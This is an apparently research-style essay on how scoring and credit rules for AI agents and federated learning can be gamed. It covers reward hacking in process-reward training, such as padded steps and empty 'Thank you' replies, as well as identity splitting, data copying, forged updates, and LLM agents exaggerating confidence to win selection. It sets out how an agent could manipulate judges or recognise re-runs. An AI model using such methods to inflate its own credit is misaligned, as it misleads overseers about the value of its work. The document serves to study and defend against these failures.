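An agent with one identity and no control over its teammates can still raise its score by choosing work that the scoring rule rewards. Some useful work is hard to see or measure, and an agent that knows this gains by shifting effort from it to work that is scored.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem in employment. In their model, an agent divides its effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. The employer pays αx + β, where x is measured performance, α is the bonus rate and β is the fixed wage. In the main version of the model, the agent's cost depends only on its total effort, so if only one task earns a bonus, the agent puts all its effort into that task.

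Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it among tasks. Suppose a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time but not how careful the work is. If a careless job is worthless, any bonus for punctuality backfires, because the builder puts no effort into being careful. A fixed wage is best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk, because the builder is then willing to divide the work as the homeowner asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that bonuses for individual projects can likewise draw people away from a team's joint work when nobody can tell who contributed what to it.

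In less extreme cases, the best bonus is weak rather than zero. Let d be the amount of effort that the agent withdraws from the unmeasured task for each extra unit it puts into the measured one. If another unit of effort is worth B₁ on the measured task and B₂ on the unmeasured task, and risk plays no part, the best bonus rate is

α = B₁ − d × B₂.

With B₁ = 3 and B₂ = 5, the best bonus rate is 3 if the tasks don't compete for effort (d = 0), 1 if d is 0.4, and zero if d is 0.6. If d is above 0.6, the employer should penalise the measured work. If work on one task makes the other easier, d is negative and the best bonus rate is above 3.

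A deployed language-model agent follows instructions without pay, so it probably fits the fixed-wage assumption better than most employees do. But the assumption fails during training, because a model can't learn from a constant reward.

### Ten units of effort

Suppose an agent can spend each unit of effort on a scored step, which adds 3 to the team's result, or on helping teammates, which adds 5. The scorer gives the agent full credit for the scored step but only a share m of the credit for helping. A unit of help therefore adds 5m to the agent's score, so the agent helps only if 5m is more than 3, or m is more than 0.6.

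| Share of help credited (m) | Score for ten units on scored steps | Score for ten units of help | What the agent does | Team's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | Scored steps | 30 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 20 | Scored steps | 30 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 40 | Help | 50 |
| 1 | 30 | 50 | Help | 50 |

If m is 0.4, the agent raises its score from 20 to 30 by abandoning its teammates, a manipulation gain of 1.5. This also lowers the team's result by 20, whereas the splits and hidden build instructions in earlier examples left it unchanged.

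m can be low even when the scorer computes coalition values exactly. Suppose the agent can do the scored steps alone, but its help is useful only if one particular teammate is there to act on it. Leave-one-out scoring gives the agent full credit for the help, so m is 1. The Shapley value splits that credit equally between the agent and the teammate, so m is 0.5 and the agent stops helping. If the help needs two teammates, m falls to 1/3 under the Shapley value and 1/4 under the raw Banzhaf value. Dividing the team's whole result equally avoids this problem because it reduces the credit for both kinds of work by the same factor, so helping remains the better choice.

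Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest changing the jobs as well as the pay. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with a strong bonus, and the rest to another worker on a fixed wage. Designers of software teams can easily assign roles this way, but some help is hard to separate from the scored work. For example, the agent that wrote a piece of code is often the best one to answer questions about it.

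### Ways to combine step scores

Many training methods score an agent's work step by step, often with a process reward model, a second model that rates each step of a solution. The designer then has to combine the ratings into one number. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) points out that different ways of combining the same ratings can rank the same solutions differently.

Adding up the step scores rewards an agent for padding its solution. Four steps that score 0.8 each total 3.2, and six more steps at 0.5 raise the total to 6.2. If the solution instead gets the score of its weakest step, the six extra steps lower its score from 0.8 to 0.5. The last two columns below show a solution with one flawed step, before and after the agent adds six easy steps that score 0.95.

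| Rule | Four steps at 0.8 | Plus six at 0.5 | Three at 0.8, one at 0.2 | Plus six at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.2 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 8.3 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Product | 0.41 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Weakest step | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average penalises poor filler but rewards easy filler, which can then hide the flawed step. The product and the weakest-step rule resist both kinds of filler but reward an agent for leaving out a difficult step. If the agent deletes the step that scored 0.2, the product rises from 0.10 to 0.51 and the weakest-step score from 0.2 to 0.8. Checking the final answer won't always expose the missing step, because a solution can lose a necessary step and still end with the same answer.

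*VeriGate* (2026) objects to single combined scores because one biased step score can distort the reward for the whole solution. The weakest-step rule is especially vulnerable to such errors. If a scorer wrongly gives a low mark to one sound step in ten, a solution with ten sound steps has a 65% chance of getting at least one low mark. *VeriGate* instead credits each step with the scores of the steps that follow it. This credit is again a sum, so another part of the reward has to keep solutions from growing longer.

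As a compromise, *SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies a score for useful steps by factors that shrink as the proportion of redundant or mistaken steps grows, and by another that shrinks slowly with length. It limits the factors so that no single kind of fault can reduce the whole reward to zero.

### Training on summed and weakest-step scores

The most direct comparison is in *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), which trained three open Qwen2.5 language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. In the summed version, each step got credit for its own score and those of later steps. In the other, every step up to and including the weakest got the weakest step's score, and later steps got nothing.

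Training on the sum of step scores collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. The process reward model tended to score planning steps highly, so the language model learned to plan without solving anything. Adding rewards for correct final answers did not prevent the collapse.

Training on the weakest step remained stable for over 200 updates. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, at each run's best saved point:

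| Model | Untrained | Weakest-step scores only | Correct answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Runs with step scores also needed about 30% as many updates to match the accuracy of training on correct answers alone. In the last column, only one problem in ten had a known answer.

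The choice of the best saved point matters because training on weakest-step scores alone also failed eventually. At update 270, accuracy fell sharply while the step scores kept rising. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you" or with nothing. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it rates each step without information about whether more steps follow. Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in every run without known answers, so the weakest-step rule only delayed exploitation of the scorer.

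Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, compared scoring a reply by its weakest step with scoring it by the average of its steps, rather than the sum. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions without giving it the answers. With the weakest-step rule, accuracy across four sets of questions rose from 63.5% to 74.0%. With the average, the reward rose to its maximum while accuracy fell. Their weakest-step method also scored any reply without a readable final answer zero, which rules out the empty replies that Cheng and colleagues saw.

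Averaging step scores also encouraged padding in the *ScalePRM* experiments (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). One reward gave 40% of its weight to the fraction of steps that a judge marked correct and 60% to the judge's overall verdict. The model learned to break simple arithmetic into more and more steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and 39 later.

Even a small gain from this can drive training. If the judge marks two steps wrong in each version, the fraction of correct steps rises from 17/19 to 37/39, which adds only about 0.02 to the reward. But the training method compares several solutions to the same problem and rescales the differences in their rewards. When all the solutions get the same verdict, the fraction of correct steps alone determines which ones the model learns from.

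Rahman and colleagues saw the opposite failure with a reward that divides each step's score by the number of steps. The model trained on this reward packed its whole solution into one step. Cheng and colleagues also got one-step solutions from a baseline that penalised solutions with more steps.

The weakest-step rule has less of an advantage when the model also gets a reward for correct answers. In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) compared it with an averaged step score, with that reward included. On a standard set of 500 problems, a small model answered 64.2% correctly with the weakest-step rule and 64.0% with the average, and a larger one 71.4% and 71.0%. The gap was wider when the larger model had many attempts at each contest problem. Averaged over 8 to 128 attempts, it solved 57% with the weakest-step rule and 38% with the average on one set, 35% and 29% on another, and 92% and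 84% on a third. The first two sets contain only 30 problems each, so one problem can shift a result by more than three points. Ding and colleagues still object that the weakest-step rule discards most of the information in the step scores.

If a model has learned to fool the scorer, no way of combining the scores can make up for it. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), training on step scores alone collapsed within 40 updates with each of three process reward models, including the one from Cheng and colleagues. With that reward model, the trained model's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 55.2% and then fell to zero.

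These experiments trained single models, mostly on mathematics. In a team, the designer must also decide whose steps to combine. If each agent's score is the score of its own weakest step, the agent gets nothing for helping others. If every agent's score is that of the weakest step in the whole log, an agent can gain by helping a colleague repair that step. But all the agents then get the same score, and a single step wrongly scored too low can lower it.

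### Why judges favour visible work

A team's log shows a judge the searches, checks and reports, but it may show little sign of a short answer that saved a colleague hours of work, and no sign of a mistake that an agent avoided. The judge also tends to score each step on whether it looks sensible, and a fifth check of the same file can look sensible even if it changes nothing. One measurable result is the bias towards longer logs that *BabelJudge* described.

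Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, measured how such a judge can change an agent's behaviour. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 716 film-trailer editing tasks. One version learned only from the score for the finished work. A second also got a score for each turn from a language-model judge. A third got the same turn scores, but the researchers gradually reduced their weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50.

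| Training reward | Tool calls per run | Runs that hit a limit | Score for finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 61 | 1.5% | 0.284 |
| Finished work only | 52 | 0.3% | 0.413 |
| Finished work and turn scores | 166 | 44.1% | 0.334 |
| Turn scores phased out | 100 | 6.2% | 0.447 |

Compared with an agent scored only on finished work, the agent trained with permanent turn scores looked at more images, reasoned at greater length and used over three times as many tools. The judge's scores kept rising, but late in training the agent often went on gathering evidence until it ran out of turns and delivered nothing.

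The turn scores did contain useful information. On the longest tasks, which involved sound and transitions, using them raised the score for the finished work from 0.201 to 0.239, or to 0.293 when the researchers phased them out. The judge had rated 36% of the untrained agent's turns on those tasks as harmful and 17% as helpful, so a single score for the whole run would have rewarded or punished many turns wrongly.

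The experiment shows that a judge's preference for visible work can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent never intends to exploit that preference. The agent worked alone, so the experiment didn't test whether it would have neglected teammates to please the judge.

A better judge may not be enough, because the log can lack the necessary information. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for assigning credit, proves that a log may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a hidden setting makes the Tester post a warning in half of its runs and stay silent in the others, and the team succeeds every time. Two different situations would produce this same log. The warning may have been essential in the runs where the Tester posted it and would have been harmless in the others, so that posting it raises the average chance of success from 50% to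 100%. Or it may have made no difference where the Tester posted it and would have ruined the other runs, so that posting it lowers the average chance from 100% to 50%.

Zehle's attribution model compares several runs and their results, which gives a judge more evidence. If an agent speaks several times in a run, the model's input includes only its last output. The agent therefore gains nothing by padding the log with extra messages, but any help it gave earlier is also hidden. When all the runs have the same result, the model has to rely on the outputs themselves, and credit may again depend on how good they look.

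### Remedies and what an informed agent could still do

The simplest remedy is to score only the final result. Filler then earns nothing, and if each agent's reward is the team's full result, helping a teammate counts as much as any other work. An informed agent could still neglect whatever the final tests don't measure, such as whether others can maintain its code. It could also do very little and rely on its teammates.

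Scoring only the result can also slow learning. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis model trained with step scores reached 78.7% on one benchmark and 64.8% on another, and beat a model trained only on final results, whose reward stopped rising after 200 updates. Zhao and colleagues phase out step scores during training, which keeps some of the scores' early benefit and bases later training on the final result.

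Another remedy is to credit each step with its effect on the result, which the scorer can measure by replaying the run with an alternative step. Zhang proves that the average difference between the two versions' results is an unbiased estimate of that effect if both versions start from the same state and continue under the same conditions. Under this rule, filler earns zero on average, and help gets full credit.

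An informed agent could still create a problem and then solve it, as the Planner did with the build instructions, unless the scorer also counts the step that created the problem. It could also split one useful message into two parts that are useless on their own and get full credit for each, as the Coder did under leave-one-out scoring.

A third approach, from Yang and colleagues, sets each agent's total credit to its Shapley value and uses a judge's message scores only to divide that amount among the agent's messages. If the Tester's Shapley value is 12, it gets 12 whether it sends three messages or thirty. The agent can still try to raise its Shapley value by splitting or weakening the comparison team. Training may also still reinforce padding, because a message that the judge wrongly approves gets part of the credit, and the model learns to write more like it.

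It matters whether each agent has its own cap or the whole team shares one. In *DRACO* (2026), a step's share of a run's credit depends on the judge's grade and not on its length, so an agent gains nothing by making a step longer but does gain by splitting it in two. If a run has four steps with equal grades, each gets 1/4 of the credit. If one agent splits its step into two that each get that same grade, it holds two of five equal shares, or 2/5. Its share is now 1.6 times as large, the same increase an agent in a team of four gets by entering under two names when credit is divided equally. *DRACO* treats each block of code that the agent submits as one step, so the scorer can't choose the boundaries, but the agent may still have some freedom over how much work to put in a block.

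A designer can also cap only the credit for visible work. In the ten-unit example, if an agent can earn at most 12 points from scored steps, it reaches the cap after four units. If help earns any credit, the agent spends the other six units on help, and the team gets 12 + 30 = 42 instead of 30. An informed agent would reach the cap with the easiest steps that count. The designer also has to know roughly how much scored work is needed, because a cap that is too low discourages work the team needs.

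Finally, scoring a few randomly chosen steps after the work is finished doesn't fix the faults of a sum. If the scorer draws two of the ten steps that total 6.2 and multiplies their combined score by five, the expected score is still 6.2, and filler raises it as much as before.

Random selection is more useful when measuring the effect of every act of help would take too many resources. A scorer could measure one in ten at random and give ten times the credit for each. On average, the agent then gets full credit for helping. Without the multiplication, m would be only 0.1, and the agent would stick to scored steps. But larger, rarer rewards add noise to training, and a risk-averse agent may still prefer the certain 3 points from a scored step.

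An agent that knows the sampling rule could also add harmless steps to make a bad one harder to find. If the scorer draws two steps out of ten, it has a 20% chance of drawing a particular bad step. If the agent stretches the log to twenty steps, the chance falls to 10%. Drawing a fixed proportion of the steps keeps the chance at 20%, but then the scorer has to check more steps whenever an agent writes a longer log. Work that leaves no record can't be drawn, so the agent still has a reason to avoid doing it.

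## Simulated attacks on contribution scores in machine learning

Most of the gains in the earlier proofs come from small games with invented values. Machine-learning researchers have measured the gains from similar manipulations when the coalition values come from trained models.

In these experiments, several parties, such as companies or hospitals, help train one shared model. Sometimes each party hands over its data. In federated learning, each party (called a client) instead keeps its data, trains a copy of the model on it, and sends a server only the resulting changes, called an update. The server averages the updates into a new shared model, sends that model to every client, and repeats this for many rounds. A group's coalition value is the performance of a model built from that group's data or updates. The server usually measures this performance on examples set aside for the purpose,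 called the validation set.

A small classifier trains in seconds, so researchers can calculate the contribution scores, program one party to misbehave, and calculate them again. These experiments measure how much a party would gain from a manipulation, but they can't show how many parties would try it, because the attacker is a script.

### Splitting and copying data

Burnat and Davidson built DataMarket-Gym, a benchmark for attacks on data markets. In its main experiment, eight providers each own 60 examples of an artificial classification task. The coalition value is the accuracy of a simple classifier on 200 validation examples. One provider either splits its data among three names or enters copies under extra names. It follows a fixed script and needs to know nothing about the other providers' data. These are the average manipulation gains over 50 random seeds:

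| Rule | Three-way split | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division among names | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| Equal pay per example | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Shapley | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Raw Banzhaf | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Shapley, similar examples grouped | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Shapley, examples from one source grouped | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Shapley, grouped by true owner | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Slightly altered copies gave almost the same results as exact ones.

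Equal division is the most exposed to splitting. The attacker holds three of ten names instead of one of eight, which multiplies its share by 2.40 regardless of the data.

Under the Shapley value, splitting into two, three or four names gave gains of 1.37, 1.60 and 1.78. The earlier formula for teams that need every member would give 1.78, 2.40 and 2.91. The measured gains are probably smaller because a classifier can still perform fairly well when any one provider is missing.

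The leave-one-out averages are below 1, but their standard errors are 0.36 and 0.46, so the attacker may not have lost anything. Removing one of eight providers changes the accuracy very little, which probably leaves the honest score close to zero and makes the ratio unstable. The raw Banzhaf results are much more precise and are consistent with the theory that a third identity often lowers the splitter's total score. Burnat and Davidson did not test the normalised Banzhaf value.

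The last three rows are quotient rules, which group linked entries before scoring them. Grouping similar examples reduced the gain from copying, from 1.74 to 0.96, but had no effect on the gain from a clean split, in which the three names hold different examples. Grouping by source records didn't reduce that gain either, because the records link a copy to its original but don't link two separate examples from the same provider. Only grouping by true owner removed the gain from a clean split.

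The pattern held with six providers and with easier and harder tasks. The Shapley gain from copying stayed between 1.69 and 1.81, and the gain from a three-way split stayed between 1.50 and 1.76.

### When the scorer links the wrong data

Loosening the definition of "similar" to catch altered copies backfired in DataMarket-Gym. With a similarity threshold of 0.85 instead of 0.99, a clean split yielded 1.84, more than the 1.60 it yielded with no grouping. The loose threshold put examples from honest providers into the attacker's clusters. The benchmark then divided each cluster's score equally among the names in it, so the attacker, using three names, collected three shares of credit that other providers had helped to earn.

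To measure this effect, Burnat and Davidson started from the true owners and added random errors. The attacker entered slightly altered copies, which gave a gain of 1.71 with no grouping:

| Pairs from different owners wrongly linked | Manipulation gain |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 |
| 5% | 1.20 |
| 10% | 1.43 |
| 20% | 1.89 |
| 40% | 2.46 |

The defence becomes worse than having none at a false-link rate between 10% and 20%. Missing links did far less damage. The gain was only 1.13 when the scorer missed 40% of the true links and made no false ones. When it is unclear whether two entries are linked, the scorer should therefore leave them unlinked.

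The gain also depends on how the scorer divides a cluster. At a 20% rate of false links, dividing by the number of distinct examples instead of the number of names cut the gain from 1.80 to 1.38 for altered copies and from 1.82 to 0.84 for a clean split. The simulated false links were independent of each other, whereas real ones would probably fall mostly on honest providers whose data happen to be alike.

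No single threshold suits every kind of data. In smaller tests with four providers, thresholds of 0.90 and above stopped altered copies of photographs. For news articles, the threshold had to be 0.90 or lower; a threshold of 0.95 failed to stop the copies, and the gain was 1.78. The same small alteration changes the numerical representation of a text much more, relative to its size, than that of a photograph.

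Burnat and Davidson propose estimating the usable range of thresholds in advance from how similar typical examples are. On a new set of photographs, they predicted that any threshold from 0.78 up would work. The gain was 2.00 at thresholds up to 0.65, 1.70 at 0.75 and 1.00 from 0.80 up. However, the altered copies had a gain of 1.00 on these photographs even without a defence. The test therefore shows that the method can avoid harmful thresholds, but not that it can stop an attack that would otherwise succeed. Copying may have had so little effect because each provider held a different class of picture, and the classifier needed them all.

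### Making copies pay for themselves

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* redefined the coalition values instead of grouping the entries. One party supplied images of the handwritten digits 0 and 8, and another supplied 2 and 8, to train a model to tell the three digits apart. The second party then entered up to four extra copies of its data. When the coalition value was the model's accuracy, the second party's combined Shapley value rose with each copy and the first party's fell. Under the redefined values, the two parties' shares stayed equal.

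The new coalition value is the model's accuracy plus each member's improvement over a model trained on its own data alone. Each entry also pays for its improvement, and the market distributes these payments in proportion to the Shapley values.

Suppose two parties each reach 60% accuracy alone and 90% together. Each pays 30 for a 30-point improvement and receives half of the 60 collected, so neither gains nor loses. If one party enters its data twice, the market collects 90 from the three entries. The copier's combined share is still half, so it receives 45, but it has paid 60. It therefore loses 15, and the honest party gains 15. If the coalition's value were just its accuracy, the copier's share would have risen from 1/2 to 5/9.

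The proof assumes that copies don't change the model. In a separate test, ten parties each supplied 1,000 images of one digit, and one party entered up to 50 copies. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, although copying the 4s made the model a little worse at recognising 0s. The proof also assumes that a dataset becomes more useful as other parties join, whereas many learning curves show diminishing returns.

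### Misreporting data while the scorer tests smaller groups

A party may not need false names if it takes part in the measurement. Zheng, Cai and colleagues studied markets in which the server never holds the data in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (2025). Each client owns several blocks of data, such as apartment listings from different regions. After the clients train the shared model, the server scores the blocks by having clients train new models on smaller sets of blocks. A client can then train on data other than what the server requested, without harming the shared model, which is already finished.

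The attacker wants some of these groups to do well and others badly. The Shapley value scores a block by how much it improves the results of the groups it joins, so a group's good result raises the score of every block inside the group and lowers the score of every block outside it. A client often has blocks both inside and outside a group. Under the Shapley weights, a client with a third of all the blocks gains when a group does well if it supplies more than a third of that group's blocks, and gains when the group does badly if it supplies less than a third.

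For example, one client owns blocks a and b, and another owns c. Every block adds 10 to any group, so the honest scores are 20 and 10. The first client owns two-thirds of the blocks, but it supplies all of the groups {a} and {b} and only half of {a, c} and {b, c}. Its score therefore rises when the single blocks do well and the mixed pairs do badly. Each of these four results has a weight of 1/6 in its score, positive for the single blocks and negative for the mixed pairs. If the client raises each single-block result by 10 and lowers each mixed-pair result by 10, its score rises to 26.7 and the other client's falls to 3.3.

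Zheng and colleagues ran 90 trials with three clients and 11 or 12 blocks, and picked the attacker at random each time. The attacker knew the scoring rule and which blocks belonged in each group, but didn't need to see the others' data. Its score rose by these percentages:

| Rule | Apartment rents | Bank customers | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
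| Shapley | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Raw Banzhaf | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Beta Shapley | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Beta Shapley is a semivalue with adjustable weights for groups of different sizes. In the bank and health tests, the attacker could only lower a group's result, and did so only where this would not also help the attacker's rivals. No group met that condition under Beta Shapley, so the attacker lowered no results, and the two zeros don't prove that the method is safe.

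Zheng and colleagues describe the 53,265% rise in the attacker's leave-one-out score as four orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 534, which is less than three orders of magnitude. The percentage is large mostly because the score started at about 0.004. It rose by 1.99, which is still almost five times the 0.42 rise in the attacker's Shapley value. Leave-one-out scoring removes one block at a time and leaves the client's other blocks in place, so the client can use them to spoil the result and make the missing block look essential.

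False scores can also lead to poor choices of training data. When the server picked the two apartment blocks with the highest Shapley values, a model trained on their data was 89.9% accurate if everyone had been honest and 83.5% accurate after the attack.

### How Truth-Shapley removes the motive

Truth-Shapley, the rule that Zheng and colleagues propose, first calculates a Shapley value for each client, treating its entire dataset as one player. Each group tested therefore includes either all of a client's data or none of it. A client can't affect a group that excludes it, and it gains whenever a group that includes it does better, so it has no reason to make a result worse. A second calculation divides each client's total among its own blocks of data. Lying at that stage only moves credit among that client's blocks.

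The guarantee assumes that each client believes its real data are the best it can supply. A client that held back good data during the main training could still gain by adding them in the later tests. The guarantee does not cover a client that also wants to damage the shared model.

Truth-Shapley also gives up some fairness. Two blocks that have the same effect can receive different scores if they belong to different clients, because the rule guarantees symmetry only between whole clients and among the blocks of one client. The number of models to train still grows exponentially, although more slowly than with the ordinary Shapley value of every block. For three clients with four blocks each, Truth-Shapley and the ordinary Shapley value require training roughly 128 and 4,096 models, respectively.

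A more serious drawback of Truth-Shapley is that a client can profit by registering as two, just as it can under the ordinary Shapley value, because the rule treats each client as one player. The Faithful Group Shapley Value, which is the score that the attack inflated, doesn't reward a client for dividing its blocks among several names. It is the better choice if the scorer holds the data and trains every model itself, since nobody can then misreport. Truth-Shapley is better if the scorer can verify identities but not data.

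### Inflating a score with a model update

In federated learning, a client can also send an update that didn't come from its own data. Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, showed that a client with poor data can get a high contribution score this way. The attacker uses earlier versions of the shared model, which the server sends to every client, to predict the model's next change, and submits the prediction as its own update. The attacker knows the scoring method but has neither the validation set nor the other clients' data.

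In the main tests, ten clients trained for 60 rounds on one of three image datasets, and the attacker was the client with the lowest honest score. The attack worked against all five scoring methods, including approximations of the Shapley value and the leave-one-out score. In one case the attacker rose from last place to second, but because the scores were close together, its share of the total credit was only 10.8%, compared with an equal share of 10%.

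The gain depended heavily on the scoring method. In tests with 10, 20 or 50 clients, the attacker's share rose by 6 to 54% when the server tested each client's own model on validation data, and by 97 to 873% when it scored each update by its similarity to the combined update. The largest increase, with 50 clients, was from 0.7% to 6.4% of the total.

The attacker did almost no work, taking 0.004 seconds per round to predict an update in one setup, while honest training took 1.10 seconds. Xu and colleagues also tried five methods for detecting malicious clients, and all of them did worse than random guessing. Four of the methods flag updates that differ too much from the rest, and the fifth flags updates that are too similar to each other, but the predicted updates had neither trait.

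Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, gave their attacker much more knowledge. It knew the scoring rule and the whole validation set, and saw the other clients' updates before sending its own. It could therefore search directly for the update with the highest score. Five clients trained a model on census data, and the researchers repeated each test ten times. When the attacker did this in every round, its score rose by these average percentages:

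| Clients' data | Leave-one-out | Approximate Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 2,120% | 236% |
| Different | 3,862% | 39% |

As in the previous experiment, the leave-one-out percentages are very large because the honest scores were close to zero. In absolute terms, the leave-one-out score rose less than the approximate Shapley value in both rows.

Pejo and colleagues call this level of knowledge a hypothetical worst case, though it could occur if, for example, the attacker hosted the server.

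Some of these scores are also poor measures of honest work. In another test by Pejo and colleagues, one of five clients had correctly labelled photographs, another had completely random labels, and the rest were in between. The approximate Shapley value was 0.203 for the client with correct labels and 0.189 for the one with random labels, with standard deviations of about 0.03. A score based on similarity to the shared model distinguished them much better, giving 0.215 and 0.173. But in the tests by Xu and colleagues, a score of this kind was much easier to inflate than one based on validation accuracy.

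### Lowering a rival's score

Pejo and colleagues also had the attacker try to lower one rival's score while limiting the damage to the shared model. The attacker needed only 1 to 3% of the validation set for this, but still had to see the other clients' updates.

The attack worked best when the clients had different data, because the attacker could then single out its target more easily. On the census data, the rival's leave-one-out score changed by an average of 263% when the clients' data differed, compared with a statistically insignificant 5% when the data were similar.

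The attack always lowered the attacker's own score by more than the rival's. Under the approximate Shapley value, the scores of uninvolved clients often rose. The attack therefore makes little sense for a client that wants a larger payment, but it might appeal to one that wants a competitor removed. Repeating it over many rounds also made the shared model steadily worse, so a server that monitors the model's performance would detect the decline.

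### Is it manipulation if the model improves?

An update designed to raise the attacker's own score also improved the shared model, because both scoring rules reward updates that reduce the model's errors on the validation set. Pejo and colleagues conclude that such an update "does deserve the elevated score".

This would be right if the improvement were general, but it may not be, because the attacker fitted its update to the same examples that the server uses to measure improvement. A Coder that had seen all 100 acceptance tests could likewise write a program that passes them but fails for real users. The server can check by testing the model on examples that no client has seen. If the improvement disappears, the higher score was inflated. If it remains, the attacker did add something useful, although it came from validation data that the server could have used itself.

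Credit for the predicted updates in *ACE* is harder to justify. Compared with honest training, the attack lowered the shared model's accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, and sometimes raised it. In one test accuracy rose from 50.0% to 52.5%, because a prediction based on everyone's learning replaced an update based on poor data. But the attacker added no new information, and might have helped the model about as much by staying out. It could not fairly claim credit for the work of the clients it imitated, though it could for not doing harm.

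### What carries over to agents that act and talk

In federated learning, it is a strong assumption that a participant can see everyone else's work before submitting its own, but this is normal in a team of language-model agents. They often share a log, and the last agent to speak can read all of it. An agent could predict the team's answer from the discussion and restate it. A judge that scores messages by how closely they match the final answer would score that agent highly. Re-running the task without the agent should show that it made little difference.

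Knowledge of the validation set is less likely to carry over, because an evaluator can keep its acceptance tests on a machine the agents can't reach. Agents that work on many similar tasks might still learn what the tests usually check.

Misreporting during the server's tests corresponds to an agent behaving differently when the scorer re-runs a task. If the scorer removes whole agents and uses the Shapley value, the remaining agents have no selfish reason to do badly, for the same reason that Truth-Shapley works. If the scorer instead removes a single message and lets its author continue, the author gains when the re-run fails, because the missing message then looks essential. An agent can exploit this only if it can recognise a re-run, so the scorer should make re-runs look like ordinary tasks.

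The results on false links strengthen the earlier case against identifying agents by their style, although the percentages from DataMarket-Gym probably don't transfer.

The attackers in these experiments could change only data or numbers. A language-model agent can also argue that its work was essential, blame a teammate for a failure, or persuade another agent to vouch for it. Such claims would not affect a score calculated from test results, but they might affect one assigned by a language-model judge.

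## Experiments with language-model agents that know the payoff rule

Researchers tell a language model how its reward depends on its actions, then see whether it chooses to inflate its score.

Zhou and colleagues did this with reports of confidence. Six agents, running on two small Qwen3 models and on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each found documents for a web query and stated the probability that the documents were relevant. The two highest reports won a place, which meant that the system used those agents' documents. The researchers fixed the documents and each agent's first report, explained the payment rule, and asked for a final report. Over 200 queries the agents responded like this:

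| What the agents earned | Average rise in reported confidence | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 0 | 0% |
| A benefit for winning a place | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| The same benefit, less a penalty for inaccuracy | 0.070 | 51.6% |

Confidence ranges from 0 to 1. The middle column gives the increase over the control, in which the agents only answered a second time.

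The penalty halves the problem but can't remove it. It is based on the Brier score, 1 − (r − y)², where r is the report and y is 1 if the documents turn out to be relevant and 0 if they don't. For an agent that believes the probability is q, the average of (r − y)² is (r − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first part depends on the report, so exaggerating by d costs the agent ηd² on average, where η is the weight of the penalty. Winning a place brings a fixed benefit b however small the exaggeration was. Exaggerating therefore pays whenever it wins a place and

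b > ηd².

If b is 0.1 and η is 1, an agent gains from any winning exaggeration up to about 0.32. Raising η to 10 lowers that limit to 0.1. No finite penalty eliminates these gains, because some agent can always be close enough to the cutoff to win with a small exaggeration.

In the web-search experiments b and η were both 1, so every exaggeration that won a place was profitable. An agent that maximised its payoff would have crossed the cutoff whenever it could, but only about half did. Some of this restraint probably came from poor arithmetic. When Zhou and colleagues let the agents look up their competitors' reports and the expected payoff of each report they could make, the share that crossed under the same penalty rose to 75.3%.

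### The audited pivot mechanism

Zhou and colleagues propose a payment rule under which an agent does best by reporting what it believes. On top of the benefit from winning a place, each agent receives

−G − P + (z/ε) × (x × y + η × S).

- G is the benefit that the agent gets from winning a place. Subtracting it cancels the prize that made exaggeration attractive.
- P is the pivot charge, the loss that the agent's presence causes the others. The platform works out the best selection it could make without the agent, adds up the reported value of the other agents' work in that selection, and subtracts the reported value of their work in the actual one.
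- x × y is the value of the agent's place (zero if it has none) multiplied by the outcome, so a place earns credit only if the work turns out to be good.
- S is the Brier score.
- z is 1 if the platform audits the agent's work and 0 otherwise, and ε is the probability of an audit. Dividing by ε makes up for the rounds without one.

Suppose there is one place, worth 1, and a rival reports a confidence of 0.60. An agent that believes its own chance is 0.50 could win by reporting 0.61. Its expected credit would be 0.50, but its pivot charge would be 0.60 because the rival would have had the place without it. The agent would expect to lose 0.10, plus about 0.01 from its Brier score if η is 1. If it believed its chance was 0.70, it would win by reporting that and expect to gain 0.10. The pivot charge is the standard one in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism.

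The Brier score is still needed because, without it, every report that leads to the same selection earns the same payoff. In one case, an agent with a belief of 0.165 could then have reported anything from 0.01 to 0.36 without changing its payoff.

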